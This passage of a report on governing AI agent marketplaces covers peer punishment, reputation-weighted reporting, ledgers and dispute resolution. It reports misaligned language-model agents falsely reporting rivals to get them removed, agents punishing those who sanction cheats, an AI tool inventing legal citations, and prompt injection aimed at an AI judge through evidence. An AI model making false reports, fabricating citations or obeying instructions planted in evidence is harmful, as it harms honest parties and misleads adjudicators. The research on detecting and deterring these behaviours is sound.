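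The effect of letting agents punish each other also depends on the model. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2025 study by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents decided how much to give one another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents punished sparingly and ended up somewhat better off than when they could not punish, while Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished so much that they wasted their resources. A marketplace that leaves punishment to its traders may therefore get too little from some and too much from others.

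### Punishing those who do not punish

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated 20 agents that each get a chance to cheat. Cheating earns the cheater 3 points and takes 1 from every other agent. Each of the others may notice and, if it does, can give up 2 points to take 9 from the cheater. An agent's boldness determines how readily it cheats, and its vengefulness determines how readily it punishes. Successful agents have more offspring. Vengeful agents keep losing points by punishing, while the others benefit without giving up any, so vengefulness dies out and cheating spreads.

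Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm about enforcing norms. An agent that saw somebody cheat and did nothing could now lose 9 points to each agent that noticed its inaction, at a cost of 2 points to each of them. Suppose all 18 of the remaining agents are willing to do this, and each has a probability s of noticing. Letting a cheat go saves 2 points but costs an average of

18 × 9 × s = 162s.

Punishing is therefore the cheaper choice as soon as s exceeds about 1.2%. In all five of Axelrod's runs, the agents largely stopped cheating.

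Axelrod stopped his runs at 100 generations, which was too early to see whether the norm would last. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran the same simulation 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and the norm usually collapsed in the end. Once cheating is rare, the few remaining cheats act only when hardly anyone is likely to notice. Agents that don't punish them are then unlikely to be noticed either, so vengefulness fades and boldness returns.

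Galan and Izquierdo also found that the metanorm depends on very harsh penalties. When they cut the penalty for failing to punish, and the punisher's own loss from imposing it, to a tenth, the norm quickly collapsed. They considered the lower values more realistic because people who grumble at a latecomer seldom grumble as much at colleagues who stay silent. Surprisingly, raising the reward for cheating from 3 to 10 made the norm last in almost all runs, because more agents cheated and those who failed to punish them were easier to catch.

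### Metanorms among language models

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested metanorms with eight agents running on Llama 3. The agents meet for meals in two groups of four and split each bill equally. An agent that orders the expensive meal passes most of the extra cost to the others. The prompts assign each agent one of four strategies:

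- A moralist orders the cheap meal and punishes both cheats and agents that fail to punish.
- A cooperator-punisher orders the cheap meal and punishes only cheats.
- An easy-going cooperator orders the cheap meal and never punishes.
- A reluctant cooperator orders the expensive meal until somebody punishes it.

After each meal, an agent compares its score with that of another agent chosen at random and may copy that agent's strategy. If the other agent is 2 points ahead, the probability of copying is about 88%.

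When the researchers let the model set how much each side lost from a punishment, reluctant cooperators took over, by the second round of meals in one of the two starting mixes. When the target lost three or six times as much as the punisher, the reluctant cooperators disappeared and only the two punishing strategies remained. The outcome therefore depended on the ratio between the two losses as well as on the willingness to punish.

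This is a small test, with six simulations of ten rounds each. The agents were instructed from the start to punish non-punishers, so the test shows that language models can carry out a metanorm but does not show whether they would develop one. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary.

Metanorms can also protect the wrong behaviour. Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, gave seven GPT-4 agents a version of Axelrod's game in which they discussed one another's scores before punishing. In two of ten runs with highly bold and vengeful agents, almost every agent cheated, and the group punished those that had punished cheating, regarding them as troublemakers. In two other runs, cheats retaliated on behalf of other cheats. If most carriers in a market use slower lorries than they promise, similar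 pressure could silence a carrier that complains.

### Reports as a weapon against rivals

A marketplace can combine central and peer enforcement by letting agents report violations and imposing the penalties itself. Agents then lose almost nothing by reporting, which removes the second-order dilemma. But they also lose little by making false accusations, which they can use to get rid of competitors.

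Ye and Steinhardt tested this in three simulated environments. In one, agents advertise products on social media and compete for users' votes. In another, chatbots compete to give the answer users prefer. In the third, fishing firms share a lake whose stock can collapse if they overfish. The rules came from real documents, such as Meta's advertising standards and a United Nations code on fishing. Every agent could report others, and an agent that the mechanism removed earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

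Half of the agents in each population were misaligned. Some ran on a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which related to advertising or fishing. Others had prompts ranging from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to use reports as a weapon. The researchers tested four kinds of misaligned agent in each of three environments, for a total of 12 settings.

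The simplest mechanism removed any agent that somebody reported. In the advertising and chatbot environments, it removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as the fine-tuned misaligned ones. The misaligned agents had discovered false reporting on their own, and some wrote in their reasoning that reports could eliminate competitors. More fine-tuning on bad data led to more false reports, but having more rivals did not.

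In the fishing environment, the same fine-tuned agents mostly reported real violations. A firm that overfishes leaves less for everyone else, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting it. An advertiser, however, benefits when any rival is removed, whether or not that rival broke a rule. By this logic, a marketplace has more reason to trust a buyer that complains its delivery was late than a carrier that complains about another carrier, although a buyer that wants a refund also has a reason to lie.

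### Weighing reports by the reporter's record

Ye and Steinhardt compared the simplest mechanism, Naive, with four others. Under Checked, a small language model examines the accused agent's recent actions and removes the agent only if it finds a clear violation. Checked does not penalize the reporter for a false report, so the reporter can try again in the next round. Backfire also removes the reporter if the check rejects its report. This deters false reports but punishes an honest mistake as severely as a lie.

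The remaining two mechanisms, RepVote and EscRepVote, give each agent a reputation for reliable reporting. Under RepVote, an agent with v valid reports and f false ones has the reputation

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f),

where α = 2 and β = 1. A newcomer therefore starts at 2/3, as if it had already made two valid reports and one false one. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to the accused agent's suspicion score, and the language model checks the accused only when that score reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check. Reports from an agent with a poor record count for less.

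An agent can exploit this formula by mixing useful reports with malicious ones. One response is to count each false report k times:

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + kf).

Even so, an agent whose reports are half valid and half false never falls below a certain level, which is 0.25 when k is 3. EscRepVote therefore makes each additional false report count for more than the previous one. The first counts k times, the second 2k times, and so on:

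ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)).

An agent with 10 valid and 10 false reports has a reputation of 12/23, or about 0.52, under the symmetric formula. Counting each false report three times (k = 3) reduces it to 12/43, about 0.28. With escalating penalties, the false reports count as 3 × 55 = 165, and the reputation falls to 12/178, about 0.07. The agent would need two reports to trigger a check under the symmetric formula, three under the asymmetric one and ten under the escalating one.

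Escalation is also hard on honest agents that make mistakes. A newcomer's first false report halves its reputation from 0.67 to 0.33, and it needs six valid reports to recover. If it makes a second false report before any valid ones, it needs 18. Careful agents might respond by not reporting doubtful cases, which would lower the probability of detection.

### How the five mechanisms compared

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism on how well it removed misaligned agents while sparing well-behaved ones. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. The table shows how often each mechanism came first across the 12 settings, along with its lowest and highest scores.

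| Mechanism | What happens after a report | Times first | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The accused goes | 0 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | The accused goes if the check confirms the report | 2 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | As Checked, but the reporter goes if the check rejects the report | 5 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | Enough reputation behind the reports triggers a check | 1 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
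| EscRepVote | As RepVote, with escalating penalties for false reports | 4 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Backfire came first more often, but mainly when the misaligned agents had instructions to abuse the reporting system and so kept exposing themselves. Against the fine-tuned chatbots, Backfire did worse than chance. An operator that knows its opponents might choose Backfire, but EscRepVote would be safer otherwise. EscRepVote also needed less compute for checks than Checked in 8 of the 12 settings.

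The simulations leave out several things a real marketplace would face. Agents were either good or bad from the start, and the only penalty was removal. The checks relied on a very small language model, and no agent tried to deceive it directly. Under EscRepVote, making a false report never gets an agent removed, so a liar that otherwise follows the rules can stay, though its influence keeps shrinking. Agents couldn't return under new names. If they could, an agent with a reputation of 0.07 could get back to 0.67 by registering again.

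Some of the reports counted as false were probably accurate, because the language model that labeled violations tended to miss them. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81% to 89% of agents. In a simulation, this only makes the results less accurate. In a real market, an honest agent could lose influence for reporting a violation the checker had missed, and it would need a way to contest the finding.

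### Blocking violations instead of punishing them

Regimentation avoids most of these difficulties. If software makes a violation impossible, no penalty has to outweigh the gain from it, nobody has to detect it and no innocent agent is fined. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) tested how well this works when agents behave badly, using a simulated mining settlement. A central ledger compares every attempted action with the recorded state of the world, then accepts the action or refuses it with a reason.

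The researchers disabled parts of the agents' reasoning, reset agents in the middle of tasks, replaced them with a language model and gave them false information. The agents' productivity changed a great deal, but the ledger never accepted an invalid action. In the most demanding case, agents that trusted a false statement made 5,455 invalid attempts, all of which the ledger rejected. Even with regimentation, the agents still wasted time on roughly 900 futile actions in each run.

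The evidence is weaker for agents that want to cheat. None of the language model's 2,581 claims to have finished a task was false, so they did little to test the check. Marsden and colleagues also point out that no capable agent looked for a way around the ledger. One that did might attack the records the ledger relies on instead of the ledger itself.

Regimentation also needs a rule that software can apply before an action. For example, a ledger can block a second payment on the same invoice. Regimentation couldn't easily have prevented the collusion in the Cournot market, because a firm that makes only product A in one round has done nothing wrong. The violation is a pattern over many rounds, and it depends on what the other firm does. A ban on specialising would stop the collusion but would also stop a firm from dropping a product that it makes badly. Deciding whether an advertisement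 is deceptive takes judgement, and a system that blocked every doubtful one would also block many honest ones.

Sanctions often depend on regimentation. The Controller could suspend a firm because it controlled the market software and could set the firm's output to zero. Ye and Steinhardt's mechanisms could similarly cut off an agent's rewards. Without such control, an operator can suspend a firm only by asking everyone else to stop trading with it, which again raises the question of who will bear the cost.

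A marketplace could use both for the carrier with the slower lorries. Its software could refuse to release a shipment until the carrier registers a particular lorry, and it could compare the lorry's location with the promised route. Registration can't stop the driver from taking a slower road, but it could raise the chance of catching a switch from one in five to, say, four in five. The fine needed to deter a €100 saving would then fall from €500 to €125, which a small carrier can afford to pay and the operator can afford to refund if it imposed the fine by mistake.

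## Disputes: who decides when agents disagree about facts or rules

Suppose the marketplace fines a carrier €125 for sending goods by a slower road, and the carrier's agent replies that the lorry kept to its route and the tracker was faulty. If the operator ignores such replies, it will fine honest carriers for broken trackers, but if it accepts them all, any carrier can escape a fine by making one. Somebody has to find out what happened and give a ruling that is binding on both sides.

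A dispute exists when one party claims something from another, the other refuses, and the answer affects what one owes the other. The late delivery could produce three kinds:

- A dispute about facts. The buyer's gate record has the goods arriving at 00:40 on Saturday, Paris time, but the carrier's tracker has the lorry at the gate at 23:50 on Friday.
- A dispute about meaning. Everyone accepts 00:40, but the buyer thinks "Friday" ended at midnight in Paris and the seller thinks it ended at midnight in London.
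- A dispute about priority. Everyone accepts that the goods were late, but the contract tells the buyer to refuse late goods and a marketplace rule tells it to accept them at a discount.

More evidence can settle a dispute about where the lorry was, but not one about what "Friday" means. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dispute over meaning from an early test of Kleros, an online service that leaves rulings to a jury of its users. People submitted pictures of dogs for a list, and Kleros offered a bounty to anyone who slipped in a picture that "clearly" showed some other animal. A user called Ricky got a picture of a white cat in snow onto the list. Kleros refused to pay because the cat was too hard to make out, and the jurors agreed, although Chaffer and colleagues thought the animal was unmistakably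 a cat. Both sides had the same picture and disagreed only about the word "clearly". Kleros had also built the court that ruled in its favour, which is a good reason to want a judge with no ties to either side.

### Why better contracts don't prevent every dispute

A clause naming the time zone would have prevented the argument about "Friday", but economists and lawyers have given reasons to doubt that any contract could be long enough to prevent every dispute. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects these reasons. Even a contract that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200, leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

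Some gaps remain because filling them costs too much. If a flooded road delays one delivery in 2,000, and a dispute about it costs the firms €300, a clause on floods saves them 15 cents per delivery. The clause is worth including only if writing, negotiating and checking it costs less than that per delivery. AI agents draft cheaply, so they can probably include many clauses that human lawyers would leave out.

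Easier drafting doesn't help with the other gaps in contracts. A clause that excuses delays "if the driver took reasonable care" is of little use if nobody can verify what the driver did. A seller that knows the road often floods may keep quiet about it, because raising the subject would lower the price. Parties may also leave a question open on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let an adjudicator decide it when more is known. Long contracts also create new disputes, because their clauses can conflict with each other. Going from 20 clauses to 200 raises the number of pairs that could conflict from 190 to 19,900.

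Gaps in a contract are tolerable if both sides can predict how a third party would fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a worker, each rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over, but the worker walks around it. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she expects that a court, her employer or her colleagues would hold her responsible for breaking one. The possibility of a ruling changes what she does, even though no dispute arises. Similarly, a buyer's agent can safely sign a short contract if it can predict what an adjudicator would read into it.

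### From a claim to its effect on later cases

*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) sets out messages that agents could use to take a dispute from claim to ruling. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards, and was due to expire in April 2026. Kotecha's employer, Consulate, runs the first service built on the protocol.

The buyer's agent would start by filing a signed claim that identifies the parties, the contract, the alleged breach and the amount. In Kotecha's example, a customer claims $5,000 because a service took longer than 200 milliseconds to respond. Software makes such claims almost free to file, which helps a buyer with a €20 grievance, but also helps an agent that disputes every delivery to pressure some sellers into paying a settlement.

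Next, the service notifies the seller, who can admit or deny each point and make a counterclaim. A signed receipt can prove that the message reached the seller's system, but not that it reached anyone able to answer it. Under Kotecha's draft, the service may rule against a party that misses its deadline, so a firm that retires an agent and forgets to redirect its messages could lose a case without knowing it existed.

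Both sides then submit evidence. Each file comes with a signature, a timestamp and a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The service also logs every step of the case. Each log entry includes the hash of the one before, so if someone alters an entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next one. This makes it hard to falsify a delivery record once a dispute has begun, but it can't correct a record that was wrong from the start. For example, if the carrier's tracker was still on winter time, its log will be an hour off even though the signature is valid.

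Logs also miss events outside the system. The gate record and the tracker could both be right if a guard kept the lorry waiting for fifty minutes. Payment logs also don't show what the cardholder wanted. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend up to $500 at travel merchants and books the wrong flight. The account is valid, the agent stays within the limit and the merchant does its job. According to TinyFish, Visa's rules require payment instructions defined by the cardholder and order confirmations kept for 120 days, but these record only what the parties processed. A signed mandate also fails to show what the cardholder wanted if its wording is vague.

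When nobody can establish the facts, the adjudicator needs a burden of proof, a rule about which side loses. Boer and Sileno (2018) point out in *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (since revised) that the architecture of a system of agents allocates these burdens, along with opportunities to contest a decision. For example, a marketplace that stores only the buyers' gate records in effect requires carriers to disprove them. It is usually better to put the burden on whoever can keep a reliable record most cheaply.

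If the buyer wins, software can carry out a remedy using money it already controls, such as a payment in escrow. It can't restore a production shift that the factory missed because the parts weren't there. The adjudicator also has to decide how much money the buyer lost. A forty-minute delay may have cost the buyer nothing if its warehouse was closed until Monday.

The loser may want to appeal. Kotecha mentions that the log could support appeals but defines no message for making one. A recent Quebec case shows why the grounds for an appeal matter. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), an arbitrator had used an AI tool that invented every legal citation in his ruling. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled the ruling, the first publicly reported case of its kind. The court's reason was procedural: the arbitrator had delegated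 part of his decision to the tool. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* explains that an arbitrator's error of law, even on a matter of public policy, was no ground for annulment. A ruling with genuine citations and equally bad reasoning might therefore have survived. The annulment came more than eight months after the ruling, and Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports that the parties then had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator and begin again.

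Finally, a ruling can guide people who had no part in the case. Kotecha's format has one field for whether a ruling is public and another for how much weight later panels should give it. Software can search a million past rulings in seconds, so a buyer's agent could check how panels have read "Friday" before signing anything. But private rulings don't help other traders, and a mistaken public one can mislead thousands of agents before anybody corrects it.

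### Choosing between rules that conflict

Three rules might apply when a lorry full of brake parts arrives late. The sale contract, signed in January, requires the buyer to refuse late brake parts. Under the marketplace's rules, published in March, buyers must accept late goods and claim a discount. The buyer's contract with the carrier, signed in June, requires the buyer to unload every lorry on arrival. The buyer can follow the last two rules together, but refusing the goods would break both.

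Lawyers have three traditional ways to decide which rule prevails. The rule from the higher authority can win, or the more recent rule, or the more specific one. Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, illustrates specificity with the philosopher John Horty's table manners: a general rule against eating with your fingers gives way to a rule that you eat asparagus with them. If marketplace rules outrank contracts and the two contracts are of equal rank, the three methods give different results for the brake parts:

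| Priority goes to | Accept or refuse? | Unload or refuse? | What the buyer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The higher authority | Accept | No answer, as both rules are in contracts | Accept, and then unload because the rule on refusal has already lost |
| The more recent rule | Accept | Unload | Accept and unload |
| The more specific rule | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

So an adjudicator also needs a rule about which method comes first. A marketplace could settle this case by stating that rank comes before specificity, and specificity before recency.

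When there are hundreds of rules, software has to search for compatible sets. One approach treats each rule as an argument and each conflict as an attack. In Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory, a set of arguments is admissible if its members don't attack each other and the set counterattacks every argument that attacks one of them. "Accept" and "unload" form an admissible set, because they are compatible and both attack "refuse". But "refuse" is also admissible on its own, because it attacks both of the others. In Joyce's version, every conflict runs in both directions, so any set of compatible rules is admissible. The theory excludes incoherent answers, such as accepting and refusing the same goods, but provides no way to choose between coherent ones.

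Joyce's thesis adds graph colouring to make that choice. Draw a dot for each rule and a line between any two that conflict, then colour the dots so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Rules that share a colour are always compatible. For the brake parts, "accept" and "unload" can both be red, and "refuse" has to be another colour, say blue. The program then counts how many conflicts the rules of each colour win under the chosen priority and keeps the colour with the most wins. Under recency, red wins 2–0. Under specificity, blue wins 2–0. (Joyce's printed formulas for recency and specificity have the comparison the wrong way round, so these scores follow the definitions in the text.)

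Counting wins can produce a tie even when the ranking would settle the conflict. If the sale contract outranked the carriage contract, "accept" would beat "refuse" and "refuse" would beat "unload", a 1–1 draw. Working down the ranks would keep "accept", drop "refuse", and then keep "unload" because no remaining rule conflicts with it. Joyce also shows that colouring can drop rules unnecessarily. In one example with six rules, the best colouring keeps two, although three are compatible.

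Joyce's more advanced versions curtail a losing rule instead of discarding it, so it stops applying only where a winning rule applies. If "refuse" wins, the marketplace rule becomes "accept late goods other than brake parts". If "accept" wins, the refusal rule never applies, because every case it covers also involves late goods. This is a practical reason to prefer the more specific rule, since the general rule can usually be kept with an exception.

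Joyce tested the basic method on random conflicts among 16 imaginary rules. When the aim was to keep as many rules as possible, it kept about as many as the largest compatible set contained. The test did not measure whether the surviving rules were the right ones, and somebody had to supply the priorities first.

### When there is no common order of priority

The marketplace may hold that its rules outrank contracts, while the carriers' trade association holds that its own code outranks any marketplace's rules. Each ranking is consistent and puts its author's rules first. Preferring the newer rule doesn't resolve the conflict, because neither body accepts that the other can repeal its rules. The carrier may then have a duty under one set of rules that it can fulfil only by breaking the other.

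The firms can avoid much of this by choosing the governing rules in advance. The Legal Context Protocol is an open standard for recording that choice. Integra Ledger, a technology company, developed it with the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers disputes outside the courts. According to the AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, an agent retrieves the terms of a deal before it pays and checks them against a hash. It then records the hash with the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms, which can include the governing law and the way to resolve disputes. If the buyer later produces a different contract, its hash won't match the recorded one. The AAA stresses that the protocol doesn't make an agreement enforceable. The protocol also doesn't remove ambiguity from the contract, such as a reference to "Friday" that doesn't name a time zone.

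A choice of rules binds only those who made it. Two firms can't agree to ignore a safety law or cancel the rights of a pedestrian their lorry injures. Where the parties' choice can't settle which rules apply, the bodies involved can divide the subject matter, so that the marketplace rules on payments and the association on drivers' hours. They can also recognise each other's rulings. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in most countries enforce foreign arbitration rulings unless there is a serious defect, such as failure to notify a party.

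Boer and Sileno argue against the kind of uniformity that one global ranking of rules would impose, because they think that large systems of agents need a plurality of norms and values to stay adaptable. A single ranking would also spread any mistake in it to every market at once. Under plural rules, however, firms have to find out which rules apply before each deal, and some will choose whichever adjudicator favours them.

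### What exists and what people have proposed

Research on disputes between software agents is older than language models. In 2008, Jeremy Pitt and colleagues proposed that agents in virtual organisations (temporary alliances of independent firms) use alternative dispute resolution, which includes negotiation, mediation and arbitration outside the courts. This suits agents well because the firms can agree on a cheap procedure when they form the alliance and keep the courts for exceptional cases.

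Services now in operation mostly handle disputes between people or companies. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced an AI arbitrator, available since November 2025. The AAA trained it on past construction rulings and limits it to two-party cases without witnesses, where both sides consent. As Mayer Brown (2025) describes it, the system summarises each side's submissions, the parties correct the summaries, and the system drafts a ruling for a human to review. A human arbitrator must authorise every ruling. The documents-only limit excludes cases that depend on a witness's credibility, such as a dispute over what a guard told a driver.

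Disputes over agents' purchases are most likely to arise in large numbers on payment networks. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network. In the same article, Chargebacks911, a firm that sells help with payment disputes, warns that the industry has barely addressed how to resolve contested charges by agents. According to American Banker's *Visa, Mastercard accelerate AI tools for businesses*, Visa plans to use AI to sort and document disputes. This would speed up the existing process without changing what counts as a valid complaint. Chargeflow, another vendor, notes that the standard in American credit-card rules is whether whoever used a card had "implied or apparent authority", and that as of November 2026 nobody had tested this for AI agents.

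More ambitious schemes are still proposals. Chaffer and colleagues favour three tiers, which they take from researchers at Google DeepMind. Overseer agents watch transactions and flag suspicious ones. Automated systems can then pause a transaction or quarantine an agent while preserving the evidence. Human experts decide only the cases that are new, valuable or morally difficult. Automated systems can act quickly, which matters because a faulty agent can do a lot of damage in the days a human might take to look at it. But a quarantine may also hurt a small seller that has done nothing wrong. If the seller earns €50 a day and waits ten days for a human to clear it, it loses €500. A marketplace could limit such losses by ending each quarantine after a set time unless a human renews it.

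Chaffer and colleagues also discuss a design called AETHER, in which a rotating committee of agents acts as the judge and only agents with high scores for intelligence and compliance can join. This might produce capable judges, but it doesn't ensure impartial ones, since a capable agent still has an owner. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that companies that build AI agents should not own or run the legal infrastructure that governs those agents, because of the conflict of interest.

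### How far to trust an AI judge

A judge can make mistakes, favour one side or be manipulated. We have little public data on how often AI judges do this in real disputes. The AAA's announcement doesn't report how often human arbitrators change the system's drafts, which would be a useful measure. The "fairness score" of 0.91 for an AI arbitrator in Kotecha's draft is a sample entry to show the format, not a measurement. If a marketplace judge erred as often as the small model that checked reports in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, it would get at least one ruling in ten wrong.

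Older research has measured bias and manipulation, though not in legal cases. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked language models which of two chatbot answers was better, then repeated the question with the order reversed. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases, and when it changed its verdict it mostly favoured whichever answer came first. They also padded answers by repeating the content in different words, which fooled GPT-3.5 in 91% of 23 trials and GPT-4 in 9%. Those models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. A marketplace could still use the method by running every case twice, with the parties' submissions in the opposite order the second time, and sending it to a human if the rulings differ.

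Manipulation is harder to test for, because the parties will keep looking for new tricks. A seller could hide an instruction to the judge in a delivery record. If the judge runs on a publicly available model, the seller's agent could privately test a thousand versions of its defence on that model and submit the one that wins most often. Chaffer and colleagues quote Tomašev and colleagues' warning that AI judges need robust protection against such attacks and should come from independent bodies that undergo strict performance assessments.

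*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a company and three workers over four months, with a language model playing all of them. In one setting there was no law. In another, the workers could sue and a legislature added rules as gaps appeared. The workers' average welfare score was 58.8 without law and 67.5 with it. Chance could explain that difference, since there were only six runs per setting and the scores varied widely. The experiment also added legislation, courts and penalties together, so it can't isolate the effect of the courts.

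Bias had a clearer effect. Wang and colleagues gave every ruling or new law that favoured the workers a 70% chance of being reversed in the company's favour. The workers' lawsuits fell from an average of 7 per run to 3.7, while the company's rose from 0.8 to 4.3 as it began to use the court against the workers. This suggests that a marketplace should monitor who files claims as well as who wins them, because a sudden rise in claims by large sellers against small buyers may mean that the sellers have found a bias they can exploit.

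Appeals to a human can correct some of an AI judge's errors, but they aren't always worth the cost. As a rough calculation, suppose the judge decides 10,000 disputes a year and gets 5% wrong, and a human review costs €150. Reviewing every case would cost €1.5 million. If the losers appeal 80% of the wrong rulings and 10% of the right ones, humans review only 400 + 950 = 1,350 cases, for €202,500. Assuming the reviewers make no mistakes, they correct 400 of the 500 errors, at about €506 each. That is more than an error costs when €200 is at stake in each dispute, but much less when €5,000 is at stake.

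Some decisions, however, deserve a human appeal regardless of the sum in dispute. A ruling in a €20 dispute over what "Friday" means may govern a million later deliveries, and an agent's permanent exclusion may cost its owner far more than the order that led to it. A fee can discourage hopeless appeals, but it also discourages good ones. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, workers who lost pay and had to cover a fee to file a lawsuit had a lower average welfare score, 69.6 instead of 74.7, though this difference too could be due to chance. Refunding the fee to successful appellants would reduce the problem. The human hearing the appeal also has to examine the evidence afresh, since someone who approves two hundred AI drafts a day is unlikely to catch many mistakes.

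### Doing without a ruling

Many disputes are too small to justify any procedure, and firms can avoid them in several ways. They could write the deal as a smart contract, a program that pays automatically when certain conditions are met. For example, it could refund 10% of the price if the gate record is later than midnight in Paris. The program has to specify a time zone, which removes any doubt about which one applies. But the refund then depends on the gate record, so the firms would argue instead about whether the record was right and whether the guard's delay should count. The program would charge the carrier whether the cause was a flooded road or a lazy driver. Automatic payment evidently still leaves much to dispute, since the American Arbitration Association's *AAA® Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract and Digital Asset Disputes* (2026) announced a panel that covers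 smart contract disputes, among others.

Insurance spreads the loss but usually doesn't settle the dispute, because the insurer still has to decide whether a claim is valid. Chaffer and colleagues discuss a scheme by Hu and Chen in which specialised insurer agents put up money on behalf of the agents they cover and lose it if those agents misbehave. The scheme still relies on an arbitration layer to determine whether an agent misbehaved. Cover may also be hard to get, as Chaffer and colleagues report that some large insurers are excluding AI from their policies, though newer firms offer cover of up to $50 million. A policy that pays a fixed sum for any late arrival, whoever was at fault, would avoid most arguments about blame, but not arguments about the time of arrival.

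A marketplace can also refund every small claim without investigating. Let V be the size of the claim, f the share of claims that are false and C the cost of an investigation. Refunding everyone is cheaper if

fV < C.

If an investigation costs €15, the marketplace should refund €20 claims without investigating unless more than 75% of them are false. For €500 claims, the limit is 3%. But f, the share of claims that are false, won't stay constant. Once buyers' agents discover that nobody checks small claims, they may start to file one after every delivery, so the marketplace needs to investigate a random sample and penalise the false ones. American Express's promise is a form of refund, but somebody still has to decide which purchases were "erroneous".

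The simplest alternative, at least for small orders, is to stop dealing with the other side, which requires no agreement about who was right. But this doesn't recover a payment the buyer has already made, and it is a weak threat against a sole supplier. Collective pressure can fail too. In Wang and colleagues' simulation without law, the company tried eight times to divide its workers by offering some a bonus, and in seven of those attempts at most one of the three workers kept protesting. A seller facing a boycott could similarly offer its largest customers a discount to come back.

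A marketplace can combine these methods by refunding small claims, ruling on larger ones, and sending cases in which the operator has a stake to an outside arbitrator. If there is no operator, the buyer and seller should agree on an arbitrator before the buyer pays, because once the lorry is late, the seller has no reason to accept an arbitrator who might rule against it.

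## Shared goals: when agents need a common aim

An arbitrator can decide who pays for a late lorry, but a ruling doesn't get brake parts to the factory before Monday's shift. Suppose the parts arrive on Saturday and are faulty. The agents of the buyer, the seller and the carrier have to find replacements over the weekend, and they will fail if each does only what its own contract requires. They need a common aim for those two days, even though they have apparently managed without one for the rest of the year.

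### The same goal, a joint goal, or only the same rules

Two agents that want the same result have the same goal, but that alone doesn't make them a team. If the buyer's firm tells two of its agents to replace the parts and neither knows about the other, both may place an order. If they know about each other but haven't agreed on anything, both may leave the job undone.

Agents have a joint goal when they are committed to reaching a result together and each knows that the others are committed too. Agents with different goals can also coordinate if they follow common rules. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque illustrated the difference with traffic. Drivers on a busy road adjust to each other through signals and the rules of the road, but they aren't driving anywhere together. Two drivers in a convoy are travelling together, so if the one in front turns off without warning,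 the one behind has grounds for complaint that an ordinary motorist wouldn't have.

### The duty to tell the others

In *Teamwork* (1991), Cohen and Levesque defined what members of a team commit themselves to. Let p be the goal, "working parts arrive before Monday's shift", and let q be the reason for it, "the shift is going ahead". The agents are jointly committed to p if:

1. they mutually believe that p is not yet true, meaning that each believes it, each believes that the others believe it, and so on;
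2. they mutually know that they all want p to come true;
3. until they mutually believe that p is achieved, impossible or pointless (because q no longer holds), each of them either pursues p or, having privately discovered one of these things, tries to make sure that everyone knows it.

A joint intention is a commitment of this kind to do something together, with everyone aware that they are doing it. The third condition distinguishes a shared commitment from an individual one. An agent working alone can drop a goal as soon as it learns that the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless, but a team member that learns this must still tell the others.

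Each of the three discoveries causes a different kind of waste if an agent keeps it to itself:

- Achieved: the seller's agent orders parts for €8,000 and stops work. An hour later the buyer's agent orders a second set. If the supplier charges 15% to take it back, the silence has cost €1,200.
- Impossible: the carrier's agent learns that the only road will stay closed until Tuesday and takes another job. The others buy parts that can't arrive in time.
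- Pointless: the buyer's agent learns that the factory has cancelled the shift. The seller's agent, still at work, pays a weekend surcharge for nothing.

Milind Tambe reported similar failures in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), from a military simulation with artificial helicopter pilots. In one run, a company of helicopters waited indefinitely for a scout to report that the route was clear, because the scout had crashed into a hillside. A duty to report isn't enough in such cases, so team members also need to notice when an expected report doesn't arrive and treat its absence as information.

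Tambe let agents weigh the value of a message against its cost. If u is the chance that the others don't already know, L is the loss if they act in ignorance, and m is the cost of the message, the agent should send it when

uL > m.

Even with a 1% chance that the buyer's agent hasn't heard about the first order, the expected loss is €12, far more than a message costs. Large teams can still send too many messages, as in Kim and colleagues' Minecraft test, where teams used up computing budget on talk.

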